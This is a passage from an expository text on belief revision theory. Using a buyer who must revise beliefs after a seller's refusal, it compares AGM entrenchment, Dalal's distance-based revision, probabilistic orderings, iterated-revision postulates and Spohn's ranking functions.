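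Rott also proves that the most straightforward measure of change cannot rank the possible revisions. Under this measure, a change is any sentence that the agent stops or starts believing, and one revision is smaller than another if its changes are a proper subset of the other's. Suppose the news a contradicts K, and K′ and K″ are two different consistent results that both contain a. At least one of them, say K″, contains a sentence b that K′ lacks. The agent used to believe ¬a ∨ b, because it follows from ¬a. K″ keeps that belief, but K′ must drop it, because together with a it would imply b. K″ in turn adds a ∧ b, which is in neither K nor K′. Each revision therefore makes a change that the other avoids, so neither is smaller. Rott compares this result with the 1974 arguments by David Miller and Pavel Tichý against Karl Popper's early definition of closeness to the truth.

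The buyer that rejects both p and q still believes p ↔ q, that p and q are both true or both false. The buyer that settles on B keeps p but loses that belief, so it is unclear which buyer has changed more, although rejecting both p and q seems the larger change. Counting the sentences on which each belief set differs from the original gives the same number for all seven sets in the table. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, each set differs on exactly eight of the 16 sentences about p and q.

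Every contraction of K is a subset of K, but that doesn't make contractions easier to compare, because losing less can mean adding more later. Keeping p loses less than keeping only p ∨ q, but once the buyer adds the refusal, keeping p also produces a new belief, ¬q. AGM theorists don't strictly minimise loss in contraction either. That would mean selecting a single remainder, which is what forced the buyer to form an opinion about snow in Oslo. *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)* (Rott and Pagnucco, 1997) describes partial meet contraction as a compromise between economy, which minimises loss, and indifference, which treats equally good options equally.

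Another proposal is to minimise only the loss of true beliefs, as there is no point in preserving false ones. This brings back the snow problem. If it will snow in Oslo, then "p ∧ q, or it will snow" is a true belief, and after the refusal the buyer can keep it only by concluding that it will snow. Rott proves that any revision that minimises this loss must leave the agent believing, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation.

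An agent can still have good reason to be conservative. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, argues that the reason is economic rather than logical, since beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire, and discarding them needlessly is wasteful. But some beliefs are worth more than others, and an agent that wants to keep the valuable ones must first know which they are.

### Entrenchment and explanatory value

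Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their epistemic entrenchment. Write a ≤ b if b is at least as entrenched as a, and a < b if b is more entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five postulates for the ranking:

- Transitivity: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.
- Dominance: if a implies b, then a ≤ b.
- Conjunctiveness: either a ≤ (a ∧ b) or b ≤ (a ∧ b).
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ranking.
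- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. When the agent stops believing a, it keeps each belief b for which a < (a ∨ b). The buyer has to remove p ∧ q. Since (p ∧ q) ∨ p is equivalent to p, the buyer keeps p only if (p ∧ q) < p, which holds exactly when q is less entrenched than p. So the buyer keeps the more entrenched of its two beliefs, and if they are equally entrenched, it keeps neither.

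The advice to keep the more entrenched belief doesn't help the buyer unless it has some independent way to tell how entrenched its beliefs are. As Rott explains the term, one belief is more entrenched than another if the agent would keep the first and give up the second on learning that they are not both true. The buyer learns this about p and q from the refusal, so the advice amounts to keeping whichever belief it would keep anyway.

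Gärdenfors did suggest an independent standard, that agents should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Laws of nature explain more than single facts, so an agent should generally keep a law and give up a fact. The buyer's belief p is a general claim about how the seller behaves, and q is a single fact about a cost. By this standard the buyer should keep p, conclude that the cost is not 50, and offer more.

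The standard is hard to reconcile with Dominance. Belief p implies each of its instances, such as "if the seller's cost is 50, it accepts 60", so p can never be more entrenched than any of them, even though it explains far more than any one of them. This is acceptable if entrenchment means only resistance to removal, because an agent whose beliefs include all their consequences cannot give up an instance and keep p. But then entrenchment and explanatory value rank beliefs differently, and the agent cannot simply rank entrenchment by explanatory value. It can follow the advice only when comparing p with facts that p doesn't imply, such as q.

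Explanatory value also does not clearly count in favour of p when the buyer wants to know which belief is false, because a rule that would explain many sales if it were true may still be false. If p has already predicted many sales correctly, that track record is a good reason to trust it, but a narrow belief with an equally good record would deserve the same trust.

People don't seem to favour general rules in practice. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) gave participants a conditional, a factual sentence and the conclusion that follows from them, then told them something that contradicted the conclusion. This has the same structure as the refusal, with p as the conditional and q as the fact. Participants gave up the conditional more readily than the fact. The result doesn't refute a claim about what people should do, but it weakens any argument for the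 rule that appeals to what people ordinarily do.

Even an agent that knows its entrenchment ranking cannot always follow the maxim "give up the less entrenched belief". Rott gives a counterexample that can be adapted to the buyer. Suppose the buyer ranks the worlds A, B, C, D, from nearest to farthest, and learns that p is false. Two of its beliefs, q and "if q, then p", together imply p, so it must give up at least one of them. The farther the centre is from the nearest world in which a belief is false, the more entrenched the belief is. That world is B for q and C for "if q, then p", so q is less entrenched. But the nearest world in which p is false is C, where q is true. Under AGM, the buyer therefore keeps q and gives up "if q, then p", the more entrenched belief. The maxim is safe when the conjunction of the two beliefs is equivalent to the negation of the news, as with p and q in the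 case of the refusal, but that is also the case in which the maxim was circular.

### Where the beliefs came from

A belief set does not distinguish between beliefs that an agent holds independently and those that only follow from other beliefs. For example, anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because it follows from the first belief. A belief base contains only the independent beliefs. The agent derives the rest from these and gives up any that lose their support.

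The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which it matters which beliefs are basic. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

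Bases also narrow the buyer's options. One method, kernel contraction, finds every smallest group of basic beliefs that implies the sentence to be removed and takes at least one belief out of each group. If the buyer's basic beliefs are p and q, the only smallest group that implies p ∧ q is the pair. The buyer can remove p, q or both, so it can reach only three of the seven belief sets in the table and can no longer conclude that both beliefs are false. If a single informant supplied both beliefs, and the buyer thinks the informant is either right about both or wrong about both, the buyer's basic beliefs might instead be p and p ↔ q. It can then keep p ↔ q and conclude that both p and q are false, but it cannot keep q and give up p.

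A base therefore helps determine which answers are available, but the buyer still has to choose among them. Recording more about where a belief came from can add candidates. If the buyer got q from an invoice, its basic beliefs might be p, that the invoice lists the cost as 50, and that invoices are accurate. It must then choose among three beliefs instead of two. The added detail is still useful, because it shows that if the buyer stops believing invoices are accurate, it will also lose its belief in every other cost it took from one.

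Methods that work on bases can also give different results depending on how the agent writes its beliefs down. A buyer that stores "p and q" as a single sentence has to remove the whole sentence and keeps only the refusal. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, found it counterintuitive that such minor variations in wording should change the result. The best reply is that the variations need not be minor. If the division into basic beliefs shows which ones have separate support, then an agent with two separate reports should revise differently from an agent with one joint report. The objection still applies to a database whose entries reflect only a programmer's habits.

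Some theorists don't think bases are needed to tell Abe and Bob apart. They assign them the same belief set but different selection functions. Abe's gives priority to the belief about Ms Smith's vote, and Bob's to the link between her vote and the party's position. This reproduces both responses but, unlike the bases, doesn't explain why the priorities differ.

Bernhard Nebel studied contraction in which an agent keeps as many basic beliefs as it can. Doyle reports that this may violate the last AGM contraction postulate, the counterpart of Subexpansion, unless the agent also ranks its basic beliefs. In Doyle's example of such a ranking, an agent has 1,001 basic beliefs of nearly equal value and must give up either the best one or all the others. Nebel's method compares the two options by their best members, so the agent discards a thousand good beliefs to save one that is barely better.

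### Counting changed facts

Dalal proposed a method that needs no ranking of beliefs. It measures the distance between two worlds by counting the atoms (the simplest sentences of the language) that are true in one and false in the other, which computer scientists call the Hamming distance. When news contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent considers every world that differs by one atom from a world it thought possible. If the news is true in some of these worlds, the agent now treats those worlds as the possible ones. Otherwise it considers worlds that differ by two atoms, and so on.

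Worlds B and C are each one change away from A, and D is two. After the refusal, the buyer considers only B and C possible, so it believes that exactly one of p and q is false. Dalal works through a case of the same form and gets the same result. The method satisfies all eight AGM postulates. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) confirms this using a result of Katsuno and Mendelzon. The method also satisfies a principle that Dalal called fairness, which forbids an arbitrary choice among equally good candidates. One way to make this precise is to require that renaming the atoms makes no difference. A buyer that gave up q because of the letter's place in the alphabet would violate this requirement.

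Dalal's rule gives a single answer and requires no judgement about which belief matters more, but the answer depends on the choice of atoms. Let e be the sentence "p if and only if q". A language with p and e as its atoms can express everything the original language can, since q is equivalent to "p if and only if e". In the new language, B differs from A only in e. D differs from A only in p, because e is true when both p and q are false. C differs from A in both atoms. After the refusal, the buyer is now left with B and D, and so concludes that q is false.

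| Atoms | Distance of B | Distance of C | Distance of D | Belief after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 | 1 | 2 | Exactly one of p and q is false |
| p and e | 1 | 2 | 1 | q is false |
| q and e | 2 | 1 | 1 | p is false |

The buyer has the same beliefs and receives the same news in each row. In each language, the buyer believes both atoms and learns that they are not both true. A rule that depends only on this form must treat the two atoms alike, even though the atoms stand for different claims from one language to the next. The only response that is the same in all three languages is to keep B, C and D, and believe nothing about p and q beyond the refusal.

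That response results from the "drastic" distance, which puts all worlds outside the agent's original beliefs equally far away. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) identifies the resulting operator with full meet revision, in which the agent keeps only the news and its consequences whenever the news contradicts its beliefs. In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind studied how well revision methods withstand translation from one set of symbols into another, and found that the rationality postulates don't guarantee even the most basic form of language independence. Methods that use the Hamming distance have that basic form but are less robust than methods that use the drastic distance. An agent can thus protect itself against changes of vocabulary by using the drastic distance, but when an observation contradicts its beliefs, it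 will lose every earlier belief that doesn't follow from the observation.

Defenders of the Hamming distance can argue that some vocabularies are better than others, because the seller's cost and bargaining habits are separate things, whereas e only links them. This is plausible, but logic doesn't distinguish natural atoms from artificial ones, so the agent must supply that judgement itself.

Good atoms may not be enough either. Delgrande, Nayak and Pagnucco, in *Conservative Belief Change*, compare two situations of the same logical form:

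- You believe that your upstairs neighbours, Leslie and Robin, are both away. They lead separate lives. You hear someone moving about in their flat and conclude that just one of them is at home.
- You believe that the two rooms of a warehouse are empty and that some boxes are outside. All the boxes would fit in one room. You learn that someone has moved them indoors because of rain, and you conclude only that at least one room is in use.

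Counting atoms gives "exactly one" in both cases, which is wrong for the warehouse. It would also be wrong for Leslie and Robin if they did everything together, since the sounds would then suggest that both were at home. The atoms in these examples are unobjectionable. The right conclusions differ because of what you know about flatmates and boxes.

Delgrande, Nayak and Pagnucco's own method treats the new sentence as everything the agent knows about its subject. The buyer would then believe nothing about p and q except that they are not both true, but it could keep its beliefs about unrelated matters, such as which part it wants. The method suits messages from a speaker who says as much as they know. It requires an agent that believes p ∧ q and hears "p or q" to stop believing p ∧ q, even though the message is consistent with everything the agent believed.

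Other variants of Dalal's method require further choices. *Revision Operators With Compact Representations* describes operators that rank the atoms, so that a change in one can count for more than a change in another. A buyer that counts a wrong cost estimate as a smaller change than a wrong theory of the seller then settles on B. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) discusses an operator that measures distance from the farthest world the agent thought possible instead of the nearest. This makes no difference to the buyer, which thought only A possible, but it can for an agent that considered more than one world possible.

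### Orderings from probabilities

The buyer with slight doubts could use Bayes' rule to update its credences after the refusal. Perhaps an agent can also use credences to rank worlds. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues do this in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, using an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A set of worlds is stable if every world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it put together. The smallest stable set is the first level of the ranking, and the agent believes whatever is true in every world in that set. To find each later level, the agent sets aside the worlds it has already ranked and finds the smallest stable set among the rest.

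With the buyer's earlier doubts, 0.05 about p and 0.10 about q, the four worlds have these probabilities:

| World | p | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | 0.855 |
| B | True | False | 0.095 |
| C | False | True | 0.045 |
| D | False | False | 0.005 |

A is more probable than the other three together, so the buyer believes p and q. B is more probable than C and D together, and C is more probable than D, so the ranking is A, B, C, D. After the refusal, the buyer therefore believes that p is true and q is false. If the buyer had doubted p and q equally, B and C would have shared a level, and the buyer would have believed that exactly one of p and q was false.

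Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues prove that revision by this ranking always satisfies the eight postulates and, conversely, that every revision that satisfies the postulates corresponds to some assignment of probabilities. A buyer that gives D a probability of 0.10 and B and C 0.02 each will reject both beliefs after the refusal. All seven answers are still possible, and the buyer's prior now determines which one it gives.

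This improves on a bare ranking because the buyer can check its prior. It can find out how often its cost estimates turn out wrong and how often sellers refuse a profit, and use those frequencies as its doubts. No similar record would show how entrenched a belief should be. But the method requires every world to have a probability greater than zero. If the buyer is certain of p and q, then B, C and D all have probability zero and the method cannot rank them.

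The link between beliefs and probabilities also weakens once the agent updates its probabilities. Take three worlds with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the set of all three is stable, so the agent has no opinion about which world is actual. It then learns something that is true in the first two worlds only. Under the ranking, it should believe that one of those two is actual but have no opinion about which. Suppose it instead uses Jeffrey conditionalization, which raises the probability of the news above 0.75 and keeps the first world twice as probable as the second. The first world now has a probability above 0.5, so it forms a stable set on its own, and the agent believes that this world is actual. Inclusion forbids that conclusion, because it doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the news. No probability for the news gives the ranking's result in this case.

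### Probability and the case against Vacuity

The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow think the postulates are at fault. In *Belief revision normalized*, they describe a bag that contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. You draw a ball, put it back and repeat. If you draw enough red balls, it eventually becomes reasonable to believe that the bag is biased towards red. The draw that first makes this belief reasonable must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. That is compatible with your belief, since even a biased bag yields a black ball 40 per cent of the time. But you did not hold this belief two draws ago, and one red ball and one black ball together cannot support it, so you should give it up, even though Vacuity requires you to keep it.

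Suppose the two kinds of bag start out equally probable and you believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.9. Each red ball multiplies the odds of bias by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each black ball multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 12 red balls in a row, the probability of bias is 0.899. A thirteenth raises it to 0.915, and you start to believe that the bag is biased. A black ball then reduces it to 0.895.

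A defender of Vacuity can say that you should not have believed in the bias after 13 draws, because that belief was too easily overturned. Leitgeb holds a similar view, that a belief should remain probable given any new evidence compatible with what you believe. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, reply that this stability requirement rules out too many reasonable beliefs. Suppose someone is going to toss a coin until it lands heads. The requirement rules out any opinion about the number of tosses unless you believe that the first will land heads. Yet it seems reasonable to believe that heads will come up within seven tosses, which has a probability above 0.99.

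In Goodman and Salow's account, what an agent believes depends on its credences, a threshold and a question. The agent ranks the possible answers by probability and rules out an answer if the more probable ones add up to at least the threshold. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the question is how many tosses that takes. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes that the coin will land heads within seven tosses. If the first toss lands tails, the agent believes only that heads will come by the eighth. It has given up a belief that was compatible with the news, which violates Vacuity. If the agent instead learns that heads came up within seven tosses, as it already believed, it can also rule out that the first heads came on the seventh, which violates Inclusion.

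If the buyer's question is which of the four worlds is actual and the threshold is 0.85, the buyer starts out believing p and q, because A alone has a probability of 0.855. After the refusal, B has a probability of 0.655, C of 0.310 and D of 0.034. B alone does not reach the threshold, but B and C together do, so the buyer rules out D and believes that exactly one of p and q is false, but not which one. With the same credences, the method of Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues led the buyer to believe that q was the false one. A threshold of 0.6 would lead to the same conclusion here.

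What the buyer believes also depends on the question it asks. If it asks only whether q is true, neither answer reaches a probability of 0.85 after the refusal. It then believes nothing beyond the refusal and can't even rule out that both beliefs are false. The question can also affect whether an observation counts as a surprise. In another of Goodman and Salow's examples, you are 90 per cent sure that a deck of cards is ordinary, and the only other possibility is that it consists of 52 aces of spades. You draw an ace of spades. The probability of the trick deck rises to just over 0.85, so with a threshold of 0.85 you go from believing that the deck is ordinary to believing that it is not. If you asked only whether the deck is ordinary, the card was compatible with your beliefs, since ordinary decks contain an ace of spades. If you had also asked whether you would draw an ace of spades, you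 would have believed that you would not, and the card would have contradicted that belief.

Goodman and Salow accept this dependence and think that the context usually settles the question. They suggest that theorists stop looking for exceptionless principles of revision and look for idealisations that work well in particular kinds of case. Theorists would then treat the AGM postulates as a useful simplification when an agent has a few distinct, firmly held beliefs, and set them aside when it is accumulating statistical evidence.

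### What a principled choice would be

A rule for choosing between p and q could be principled in the sense of being coherent, and the AGM postulates provide this coherence. Rott distinguishes two kinds. Inferential coherence requires beliefs to be consistent and to include their consequences. Dispositional coherence, which the supplementary postulates express, requires an agent's responses to different pieces of news to fit together. An agent that violates these constraints may keep a belief after one message and lose it after a more favourable one. But a buyer that always suspects the worst of both its cost data and its suppliers can still be fully coherent.

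A stricter standard is uniqueness, which requires any two agents with the same beliefs and the same news to reach the same result. Dalal's method meets it once everyone agrees on the atoms, and full meet revision meets it without that condition by discarding all the old beliefs. Doyle questions whether rationality requires a unique answer. If giving up p and giving up q are equally good, a rational agent might pick either, just as a shopper can pick either of two equally good apples. Keeping only what the two options share may leave the agent with a worse set of beliefs than either option would. For the buyer, believing "exactly one is false" is safer than guessing which one, but it may be less useful when the seller is waiting for an offer.

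Doyle also doubts that there is a universal method for choosing between beliefs. People may prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more recent, held longer, more probable, or from a higher authority, and these reasons can conflict. Someone who expects Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be has no obvious way to decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Doyle treats the reasons like voters whose preferences an agent must combine into one ranking. He adapts results from voting theory to prove that no method of combining these preferences meets every condition one would want of a rational method.

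Justification is another standard. An ordering is justified if the agent has good reason to think that the worlds it places nearer are more likely to be actual. These reasons come from experience with sellers and invoices, so buyers with different experience can justifiably disagree about the same refusal. Suppose one buyer has found that its cost estimates are wrong one time in ten and that sellers turn down a profit one time in twenty. It has a reason to give up q, and a buyer with the two rates reversed has an equally good reason to give up p. A buyer whose records contain no wrong estimates and no refused profits can't compare the two rates, so it has no such reason to prefer either belief.

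## What happens to the ordering after several surprises

The AGM postulates determine what an agent may believe after one surprise, but they don't supply a new plausibility order for the next one. For example, a buyer might rank four worlds from most to least plausible as A (p and q both true), B (only p true), C (only q true) and D (neither true). It learns from the seller's accounts that the cost is not 50, so q is false. B is the most plausible world left, so the buyer now believes p and ¬q. Then another customer proves that the seller has turned down a profitable offer, so p is false too. That leaves C and D, and the postulates don't determine which is more plausible. They require B to rank first after the first surprise, but they allow any of the 13 possible rankings, including ties, of A, C and D below it.

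If the second message had been compatible with the buyer's new beliefs, the buyer could simply have added it. But Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn point out in *When is an example a counterexample?* (2013) that the postulates place no constraint on the second revision when b contradicts what the agent believes after the first.

Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, observes that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote almost nothing about repeated change. A theory of repeated change must take a belief state and return another, so that the agent can apply it again. Bonanno (2009), in *Revealed preference, iterated belief revision and dynamic games*, describes a belief state as a belief set together with a disposition to revise it. The buyer's disposition is its plausibility order.

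### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997), Darwiche and Pearl argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect conditional beliefs, such as the buyer's belief that if p is false, the cost is still 50. They proposed four more postulates. Let S be a belief state, Bel(S) its belief set, and S * a * b the state after learning a and then b.

- DP1: if b implies a, then Bel(S * a * b) = Bel(S * b). A more specific message makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. Learning that the cost is above 60 and then that it is 70 has the same effect as learning only that it is 70.
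- DP2: if b implies ¬a, then Bel(S * a * b) = Bel(S * b). When a later message contradicts an earlier one, the agent believes what it would have believed without the earlier one.
- DP3: if a ∈ Bel(S * b), then a ∈ Bel(S * a * b). If the agent would believe a after learning b alone, it also believes a after learning a first and then b.
- DP4: if ¬a ∉ Bel(S * b), then ¬a ∉ Bel(S * a * b). If b alone would not lead the agent to reject a, learning a beforehand must not change that.

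*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) sets out the condition on the plausibility order that corresponds to each postulate. When the agent learns a, DP1 preserves the order among the worlds where a is true (a-worlds), and DP2 preserves the order among the worlds where a is false (¬a-worlds). Under DP3, an a-world that was more plausible than a ¬a-world remains more plausible. DP4 does the same for "at least as plausible". An a-world can therefore rise relative to a ¬a-world, but never fall.

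After the buyer learns ¬q, these conditions keep A nearer the centre than C. B is at the centre, and D can go before A, level with A, between A and C, level with C, or after C, so the four postulates reduce the 13 rankings to five. But if the buyer then learns ¬p, it will believe ¬q under three of these rankings, believe q under one, and have no view under the other, so the postulates still permit any opinion about the cost.

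### Natural and lexicographic revision

Craig Boutilier's natural revision changes the ordering as little as possible. The agent takes the most plausible worlds in which the news is true, ranks them above all others, and leaves the other worlds in their old order. In lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak and colleagues introduced, the agent ranks every world in which the news is true above every world in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Both rules produce exactly one new order and satisfy all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

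| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| After learning ¬q | B, A, C, D | B, D, A, C |
| After learning ¬p | C, B, A, D | D, C, B, A |
| Final beliefs | p is false, q is true | Both are false |

Under natural revision, the buyer goes back to believing that the cost is 50, even though the accounts showed otherwise, nobody has challenged them, and the other customer's evidence was unrelated to the cost.

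Going back to q would be right if the buyer had never seen any accounts. In that case, the seller's refusal of 60 tells the buyer only that p and q are not both true, and the buyer concludes that q is false because it trusts p. If it then learns that p is false, it has lost its reason for rejecting q. Natural revision gives the order B, A, C, D both here and in the case with the accounts, because B is the nearest world that fits the observation each time. Lexicographic revision gives B, C, D, A after the refusal and B, D, A, C after the accounts. On learning ¬p, the buyer then returns to q in the first case and keeps ¬q in the second, as it should.

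*Iterated belief revision* proved in 2025 that the two rules coincide when all the worlds in which the news is true were equally plausible beforehand. This is easy to see from the definitions, because the nearest of those worlds then include all of them.

### Rott's case for and against conservatism

One argument for natural revision appeals to conservatism, the principle that an agent should change no more than the news requires. Rott essentially identifies conservatism with diachronic coherence, his term for the fit between an agent's successive belief states. Applied to the ranking of beliefs as well as to the beliefs themselves, conservatism yields natural revision, a definite rule for any sequence of messages. The rule needs no numerical degrees of belief, and it preserves comparisons between worlds that the agent may have learned from long experience.

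But Rott also considers natural revision's lack of temporal coherence a decisive weakness. If recent information deserves priority, it should be systematically stronger than older information. Under natural revision, a new message overrides every older belief that conflicts with it, but then becomes one of the easiest beliefs to lose. The buyer trusted the accounts enough to give up q, but at the next surprise, whatever it was about, the buyer gave up what it had read in them.

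The order in which messages arrive can also matter for no good reason. *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 13* (Pacuit, 2011) gives an example in which you see a strange animal in a forest and have no prior opinion about it. Your guidebook identifies it as a bird. You look closer and see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is not a bird. Under natural revision, you stop believing that it is red. When you noticed the colour, only the world with a red bird moved up in the plausibility ordering, so red non-birds stayed level with other non-birds. If you had noticed the colour before opening the guidebook, you would still believe that the animal is red.

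Booth and Meyer's restrained revision fixes this. The agent proceeds as in natural revision but also uses the news to break ties among the remaining worlds, so red non-birds move ahead of the others. It is the most conservative rule under which the agent never completely ignores the message before last. It doesn't help the buyer, whose order has no ties to break. Restrained revision then gives the same result as natural revision, and the buyer believes q again.

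Lexicographic revision has the opposite fault, since it gives even a weak message priority over everything the agent believed before. Suppose the buyer heard ¬q as a rumour and then learns from a good source that p and q are either both true or both false. Only A and D remain possible, and the order B, D, A, C puts D first, so the buyer settles on D and gives up p. The buyer may have based p on years of dealing with this seller, and could have doubted the rumour instead.

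An agent can sometimes avoid reordering by keeping a record of its messages. Bonanno shows that, given DP1, a single order is enough if each new piece of information is at least as specific as the last. The buyer's total information is first ¬q and then ¬q ∧ ¬p. The buyer's original order puts D nearest in the second case, so the buyer keeps ¬q without a rule for changing the order. This works even if every message contradicts the buyer's beliefs, as long as no message contradicts an earlier message.

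### Stalnaker's counterexamples

DP2 applies when messages contradict one another. It is the most disputed of the four postulates; *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes the others as fairly uncontroversial. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker constructed a counterexample to DP2, which Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn examine in detail.

Two fair coins lie in separate closed boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report tails for coin 1 and coin 2 respectively. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports heads for coin 1. He says nothing about coin 2, so you should presumably keep believing Dora that it shows tails. But Elmer's report contradicts Carla and Dora's combined report that both coins show tails, so DP2 requires you to believe what you would have believed if neither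 of them had spoken, which is that both coins show heads.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the story leaves out how the reports are related. They build a Bayesian model in which the witnesses err independently and each round of reports is more reliable than the last. If the probability of an error is 0.1 for Alice and Bert, 0.01 for Carla and Dora, and 0.001 for Elmer, the probability that coin 2 shows tails is about 0.91 both before and after Elmer speaks. In another version, the two reports in a round tend to be right or wrong together. Elmer's correction of Carla then discredits Dora as well, and the probability that both coins show heads rises to about 0.90. They conclude that the example may misapply the theory rather than refute it.

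This defends DP2 only by making it inapplicable, because the model conditions on the fact that Carla reported tails, which is consistent with Elmer having reported heads. Pacuit and colleagues also accept that AGM theory itself cannot represent the independence of sources.

Stalnaker also noticed that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a single input. If you start with no opinion about the coins and apply lexicographic revision to the five reports one at a time, you obey DP2 throughout and still reach the sensible conclusion that coin 1 shows heads and coin 2 shows tails. The bad result depends on entering Carla's and Dora's reports as one sentence, so that whatever defeats one report defeats both.

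Pacuit's lecture presents Stalnaker's case against DP1, which uses three switches. A light is on if and only if the switches are all up or all down. Alice, Bob and Carla independently report that the first switch is up, the second is down and the third is up, respectively. You learn that the light is on. Either Bob is wrong and all three switches are up, or Alice and Carla are both wrong and all three are down. A cautious reasoner leaves both possibilities open. Now suppose you had first learned that a second light was on, which requires only that the first two switches match. This casts doubt on Alice and Bob but not on Carla. When you then learn that the main light is on, you should conclude that all three switches are up. But since the main light is never on without the second one, DP1 requires the same conclusion whether or not you first learned about the second light.

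The cautious reasoner also violates Subexpansion, so the example challenges the original AGM postulates as much as DP1. Strasser and Antonelli (2024), in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, present a case with the same structure about the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie. A bolder reasoner avoids the conflict by treating one mistaken report as more plausible than two, and so immediately concludes that all the switches are up. This seems reasonable when the observers are independent and equally reliable, and Stalnaker's own treatment of the coins also favors one error over two.

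Stalnaker concluded that little of substance can be said about repeated revision unless the theory explicitly represents information about sources. Suppose a buyer hears "the cost is 50", "it is not 50" and "it is 50" from the same seller. The buyer can apply any of the rules above and change its mind each time, but it would do better to stop trusting the seller.

### Ranking functions and the strength of evidence

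Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which date from 1988, make the strength of the evidence part of the input. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, presents them as the solution to the problem of repeated revision. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, its degree of disbelief, and gives at least one world 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(a), is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The agent believes a if κ(¬a) is greater than 0, and the size of κ(¬a) measures how firmly. To learn a with firmness n, the agent calculates new ranks:

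κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(a) if a is true in w,

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬a) + n if a is false in w.

The ranks of the worlds where a is true all shift by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. The ranks of the other worlds also shift by a common amount, so that their lowest becomes n. Differences in rank within each group stay the same. The rule resembles Jeffrey conditionalization, with n in place of a new probability.

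Suppose the buyer's ranks for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 6. Here is what happens when it learns ¬q from a weak source and from a strong one.

| World | Original rank | After ¬q with firmness 2 | After ¬q with firmness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 |

When the buyer then learns ¬p, it compares C with D. If the source was weak, C is nearer and the buyer believes q again. If the source was strong, D is nearer and the buyer keeps ¬q. The change comes at firmness 3, where C and D tie. A firmness of 1 gives the same order as natural revision, and a firmness of 6 or more gives the lexicographic order. So in this case an agent that follows either rule is still implicitly choosing a firmness, because it treats every message as weak under natural revision and as strong under lexicographic revision.

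The original ranks also matter. If D had rank 3 instead of 6, the order would still be A, B, C, D, but the buyer would keep ¬q at any positive firmness. The falsity of p would then add 2 to the rank whether or not q was true, which is how ranking theory represents independence. The order alone does not record this independence, so a rule that uses only the order cannot determine whether news about p should affect the buyer's opinion of q.

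Spohn therefore seems right that an agent needs to know how strong its evidence is. Rott objects that it is hard to explain where numbers for that strength come from and what justifies them. He notes that Darwiche and Pearl's preferred method uses ranks without requiring a number for each message. It lowers the ranks of the worlds where the news is true equally until the lowest is 0, and adds 1 to the ranks of all the others. Repeating a message therefore strengthens the belief. With the ranks in the table, the buyer would have to hear ¬q four times to keep believing it after learning ¬p. But the method would give four people repeating one rumour as much weight as four independent witnesses.

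Eduardo Fermé and Rott replaced the number with a comparison. In their method, revision by comparison, the input has the form "accept a at least as firmly as b" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, the buyer might accept what the accounts show at least as firmly as it believes its own bank statements. A comparison is easier to judge than a number, though the buyer still has to know how far it trusts accounts.

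The coin model suggests a way to find out. Its conclusions depend only on the orders of magnitude of the witnesses' error rates, which behave much like ranks. If one step in rank stands for a factor of ten, a source that is wrong about once in a thousand reports supports a firmness of about 3, provided the buyer had no prior opinion on the matter. The buyer can estimate the error rate from its records, just as it could estimate its doubts about p and q. For a seller it has never dealt with, it must use the error rate of sellers it considers similar.

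## Conditioning on an event that had probability zero

A buyer that is certain of both p and q gives probability zero to every world except A, where both are true, so a refusal still leaves it with 0/0. Economists usually deal with this by giving the agent, from the start, a separate probability distribution for every event it could learn, including events with probability zero, rather than deriving conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. One rule relates the distributions to one another, and the whole family is called a conditional probability system. Alfréd Rényi proposed the idea in 1955, and Roger Myerson brought it into game theory in 1986.

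### A probability for every event

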